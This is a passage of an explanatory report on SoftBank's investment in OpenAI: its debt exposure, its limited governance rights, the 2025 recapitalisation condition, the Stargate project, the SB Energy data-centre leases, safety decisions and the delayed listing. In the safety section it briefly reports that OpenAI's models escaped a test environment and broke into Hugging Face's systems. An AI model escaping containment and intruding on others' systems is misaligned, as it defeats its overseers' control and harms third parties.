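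OpenAI was a smaller part of that calculation than its prominence suggests. The stake was worth roughly $90 billion, or about ¥14.6 trillion, at the end of June. Writing it down to zero would have raised the ratio to only about 16 percent. But this assumes that SoftBank's other holdings would keep their value, and a collapse at OpenAI would very likely lower Arm's share price, which also depends on demand for AI.

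SoftBank's financial cushion has since shrunk because its listed holdings fell between July and September and it borrowed for two more OpenAI payments. Its cash had already dropped from ¥3.5 trillion to ¥2.3 trillion in the April to June quarter.

Credit rating agencies were uneasy before most of the 2026 borrowing. An analyst on the February earnings call said the agencies had described SoftBank's room within its current rating as "quite limited", according to SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026). Goto answered by restating the 25 percent limit, which is SoftBank's own policy. An agency can lower the rating even while SoftBank is within that limit. SoftBank's dollar bonds are already rated below investment grade, or "junk".

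Shareholders have been harsher than lenders. SoftBank's share price fell by more than half between its June peak and November, and 观点新媒体 linked the fall partly to worry about debt taken on for AI. In May, Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) had already pointed to SoftBank's growing reliance on a single company. Yet the banks behind the September loan offered more than the $10 billion SoftBank first sought. The banks need only SoftBank as a whole to pay the interest and repay the loan, while shareholders need its investments to earn more than the debt costs.

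## How much influence over OpenAI does the stake give SoftBank?

SoftBank owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, but the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors. SoftBank's influence has come mainly from the money it could offer or hold back. It was probably greatest in 2025, when OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion of funding if it did not reorganise.

### Who controls the company

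The Foundation's power comes from its Class N common stock, which only it holds. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI shortly before the recapitalisation. The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the power to remove them, for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, agree to a sale of the business or weaken the Class N shares.

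The same rule covers new shares that carry a vote in electing directors, with exceptions for one class of common stock. OpenAI could not have added such a vote to the preferred shares it sold SoftBank in 2026 without following that rule.

Other shareholders have some power over the board. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board this way in any 12 months. These terms come from the company's certificate of incorporation, as described in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy groups, opposed the restructuring.

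If every share carries one vote, SoftBank and Microsoft together have about 36 percent, far short of the two thirds needed to remove anyone. SoftBank might be able to help the Foundation, which owns an estimated 22 percent, block a removal, because the remaining shareholders would have about 65 percent, just under two thirds. The estimates are too rough to be sure of that margin, and the Foundation would choose the replacement in any case.

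| Decision | Who decides | SoftBank's known role |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The Foundation | None |
| Removing directors | The Foundation, or two thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | A minority vote |
| Halting a model release on safety grounds | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require it | None |
| Selling the company or changing its mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | Undisclosed, beyond any ordinary shareholder vote |
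| Listing on a stock market | OpenAI | None disclosed |

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this rule among the state's conditions for not objecting to the recapitalisation. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds.

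The Foundation's board and the company's board have almost the same members, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to chief executive Sam Altman. That weakens the Foundation as a check on the company, but it doesn't give SoftBank more power. Not For Private Gain argued that if the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would protect them from the company's largest shareholders.

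### SoftBank's rights as a shareholder

SoftBank does not appear to have a board seat. OpenAI's *Our structure* names the directors and identifies none of them as SoftBank's representative. The only non-voting observers it mentions are Kolter and a second Foundation director who was due to take the role. OpenAI added two directors in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers.

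SoftBank did not mention a board seat, an observer or a veto when it announced its two large investments. Investors who buy preferred shares in private companies often get a veto over a few matters, such as issuing new shares that would rank ahead of theirs. They usually get regular financial information too. The companies did not say in their announcements whether SoftBank negotiated either right.

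SoftBank's statements are consistent with it having limited influence. It describes OpenAI as a minority investment and has said that OpenAI decides when to list. Because SoftBank owns more than 2 percent of OpenAI, it could sue under Delaware law if directors failed to balance shareholders' interests with the company's public purpose. Such a suit would be of little use against a safety decision, because directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when making one.

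The shares SoftBank bought from employees may carry fewer rights than the ones it bought from OpenAI. OpenAI describes all its shareholders as owning "the same type of traditional stock", but this seems to refer to how they share in the company's growth. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation authorises common stock and several series of preferred stock. SoftBank received preferred shares for the $30 billion it invested in 2026. Employees normally hold common stock, and SoftBank has not said which class it bought from them.

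The clearest difference is the liquidation preference on the shares from the March 2025 agreement. It would matter only if OpenAI's share price fell by more than half from its 2026 level. The preference protects SoftBank's money but gives it no extra votes.

### The condition on the 2025 investment

SoftBank had much more leverage before it paid. Under the March 2025 agreement, the second payment would be up to $30 billion, including money from co-investors, if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. Otherwise it would be $10 billion, which could have halved the $40 billion round.

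The waterfall, OpenAI's old profit-sharing contract, capped investors' returns and gave the nonprofit everything above the caps. SoftBank's published terms applied the condition only to this financial arrangement and did not require the nonprofit to give up control.

In December 2024, three months before the SoftBank agreement, OpenAI had already proposed going further, with a public benefit corporation to run the business and a separate nonprofit to do charitable work. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review of the expected conversion two months earlier. Her office said she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later prompted OpenAI to change the plan.

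In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) said its nonprofit board had decided in May 2025 to stay in control after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. The for-profit business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder.

SoftBank approved the rest of its investment in October anyway, and paid in full after OpenAI had completed the recapitalisation. Either its condition had never covered nonprofit control, which is how the published terms read, or SoftBank chose not to enforce it.

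By October SoftBank also had less reason to threaten to cut its payment to $10 billion. It had valued its right to invest at the old price at $8 billion, and would have given up much of that expected gain by investing less.

### Did SoftBank push a charity to change?

Critics of the restructuring thought OpenAI was letting investors' interests override its charitable purpose. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI had designed nonprofit control to harness market forces without being overwhelmed by them. Other critics asked Bonta, in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, to halt the restructuring and move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit.

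SoftBank's condition illustrates what worried them. A charity's directors are supposed to ask whether a change serves the charity's purpose, but with $20 billion at stake, OpenAI's directors also had a strong financial reason to approve one and a deadline for doing so.

OpenAI answered that the change did serve its purpose, because it needed ordinary shares to raise money and to attract and keep staff, and needed both the money and the staff to pursue its mission. The nonprofit also got a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant that would give it more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years. The nonprofit's earlier equity stake was reportedly about 2 percent, although it also had the right to profits above the caps.

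Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely OpenAI was to become far more profitable than investors expected, since that is when the old arrangement would have been worth most to the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain could not settle the question because OpenAI had not published the details of the caps or the warrant. It still considered the final structure contrary to OpenAI's mission, but much better than the December 2024 plan.

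OpenAI had announced the restructuring before it and SoftBank signed the agreement, so SoftBank did not originate it. But SoftBank made delay very expensive, and the part of the restructuring it required removed the limits on investors' profits. The attorneys general had more influence than SoftBank over control of OpenAI. SoftBank's deadline may even have helped them, because OpenAI needed to settle with both states in time to get the money.

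Buying shares from employees did not give SoftBank comparable bargaining power. The money went to the sellers, so SoftBank could not ask OpenAI to change its structure in return. If anything, SoftBank needed OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI organised the October sale and set its rules.

### How much bargaining power is left?

SoftBank's 2026 agreement had no similar condition. SoftBank Group mentioned only "customary closing conditions". It made the last of the three payments in October 2026, so it has no large instalment left to withhold.

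SoftBank could still refuse to invest in later rounds, but OpenAI now has many other backers. Investors had put more than $180 billion into the company, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). SoftBank had supplied $54.6 billion by then, or at most about 30 percent. In November it was in talks to put only hundreds of millions of dollars into OpenAI's next round, according to a New York Times report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SoftBank's shrinking OpenAI check signals a shift in AI deal sizing* (2026). An investment that small would give OpenAI little reason to make concessions.

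Investors can also put pressure on OpenAI without using votes or contracts. The board fired Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. SoftBank had not yet invested, and it is hard to separate the investors' influence from that of the staff. Still, the episode is a reason not to judge SoftBank's influence only by its formal rights.

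### Stargate and the service payments

SoftBank is also OpenAI's business partner. In January 2025 the two companies announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as the project's chairman. This gave Son a formal role in OpenAI's supply of computing power, but not in OpenAI itself. The companies depended on each other, because OpenAI needed SoftBank's help to raise the money and SoftBank needed OpenAI to use the data centres.

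In February 2025, SoftBank also said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's services for its own companies, a large sum for a business that had expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024. OpenAI depends on SoftBank as a customer in this arrangement, and SoftBank could in principle buy from a competitor. But this plan doesn't show how much SoftBank has actually paid.

### OpenAI's leases in Texas and Ohio

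The leases create a much longer relationship. The landlord is SB Energy, a SoftBank-controlled developer of data centres and power plants. In January 2026, SoftBank and OpenAI each agreed to invest $500 million in SB Energy, and OpenAI chose it to build and run a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas (OpenAI, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised SoftBank, the partnership is not exclusive, so OpenAI can also use other developers.

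The Ohio site is far larger. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026) describes the lease, which OpenAI agreed to in August. SB Energy will own and operate a 10-gigawatt data centre in Pike County, and OpenAI will take 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. The chipmaker Nvidia will provide credit support for a little over half of that, with an option to cover the rest. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI has to find another guarantor if Nvidia declines.

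SB Energy depends more on OpenAI than the reverse, at least for now. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, SB Energy warns that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". The Ohio leases account for about nine tenths of the nearly 9 gigawatts contracted by customers, based on figures in 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, a Chinese account of a draft prospectus. At that point, SB Energy had no operating data centres, and construction in Ohio had not begun.

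SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire SB Energy shares, to secure it as a tenant in the Texas deal. The warrants' estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy will treat the cost as a discount on OpenAI's rent. Such a large concession suggests that SB Energy did not have the stronger bargaining position.

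The balance could change once OpenAI is running its models at these sites. Moving several gigawatts of computing elsewhere would take years, so OpenAI would depend on SB Energy to keep the power on and the buildings working. But if SoftBank used this to pressure OpenAI, it would risk both SB Energy's rent and the value of its own OpenAI shares. Singh writes in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral* that SoftBank's profits, borrowing capacity and data centre business all increasingly rely on OpenAI.

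### Has SoftBank affected safety decisions?

SoftBank has reasons to want OpenAI to move quickly. Its stated mission is to realise "Artificial Super Intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and it called OpenAI the partner closest to an important step towards that goal. Faster progress could also raise the value of its OpenAI shares. But a serious accident could destroy much of that value, so SoftBank's financial interest does not always favour speed.

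The public evidence on model releases does not show SoftBank's influence. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that his committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. Requests for more information had delayed other releases. OpenAI also paused some training and testing in 2026 when its Astra model approached a critical level of hacking ability. These delays conflict with an investor's short-term interest in releasing products quickly.

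The evidence is limited, however, because Kolter was describing his own committee and many safety decisions happen before a model reaches it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. None of this is evidence of SoftBank's influence, but outsiders would find it hard to detect private pressure from an investor.

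Financial pressure could affect safety even if SoftBank does nothing. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the Foundation's warrant, which depends on a steep rise in OpenAI's share price, would encourage the Foundation to favour speed over caution. OpenAI's managers also know that they will need to raise more money, from SoftBank or others.

### The planned listing

SoftBank's interest in OpenAI's decisions is clearest on a stock market listing, which would give SoftBank's OpenAI shares a market price and make them easier to sell or borrow against. Yet OpenAI has postponed the listing.

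OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing. It had not decided on timing and warned that it "may be a while" (Axios, *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, 2026). Three weeks later, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Altman might wait for a higher valuation, and the news hurt SoftBank. In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety, and told Fortune "we don't feel pressure on that". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

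Altman's stated reason for the delay differs from the reported one, though both may be true. Neither suggests that SoftBank set the timing. The delay is mild evidence that SoftBank couldn't force an early listing, but it might have been content to wait if it expected a higher price.

OpenAI does not appear to have made its draft listing papers public, so the public can't yet use them to check what rights SoftBank has. A US listing would require OpenAI to name shareholders who own more than 5 percent and explain how its different classes of shares vote. SoftBank would lose its liquidation preference when OpenAI listed.

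OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said the company will keep its structure after listing, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that the Foundation will keep its power to appoint and remove directors, and that the safety committee's contractual rights will survive.
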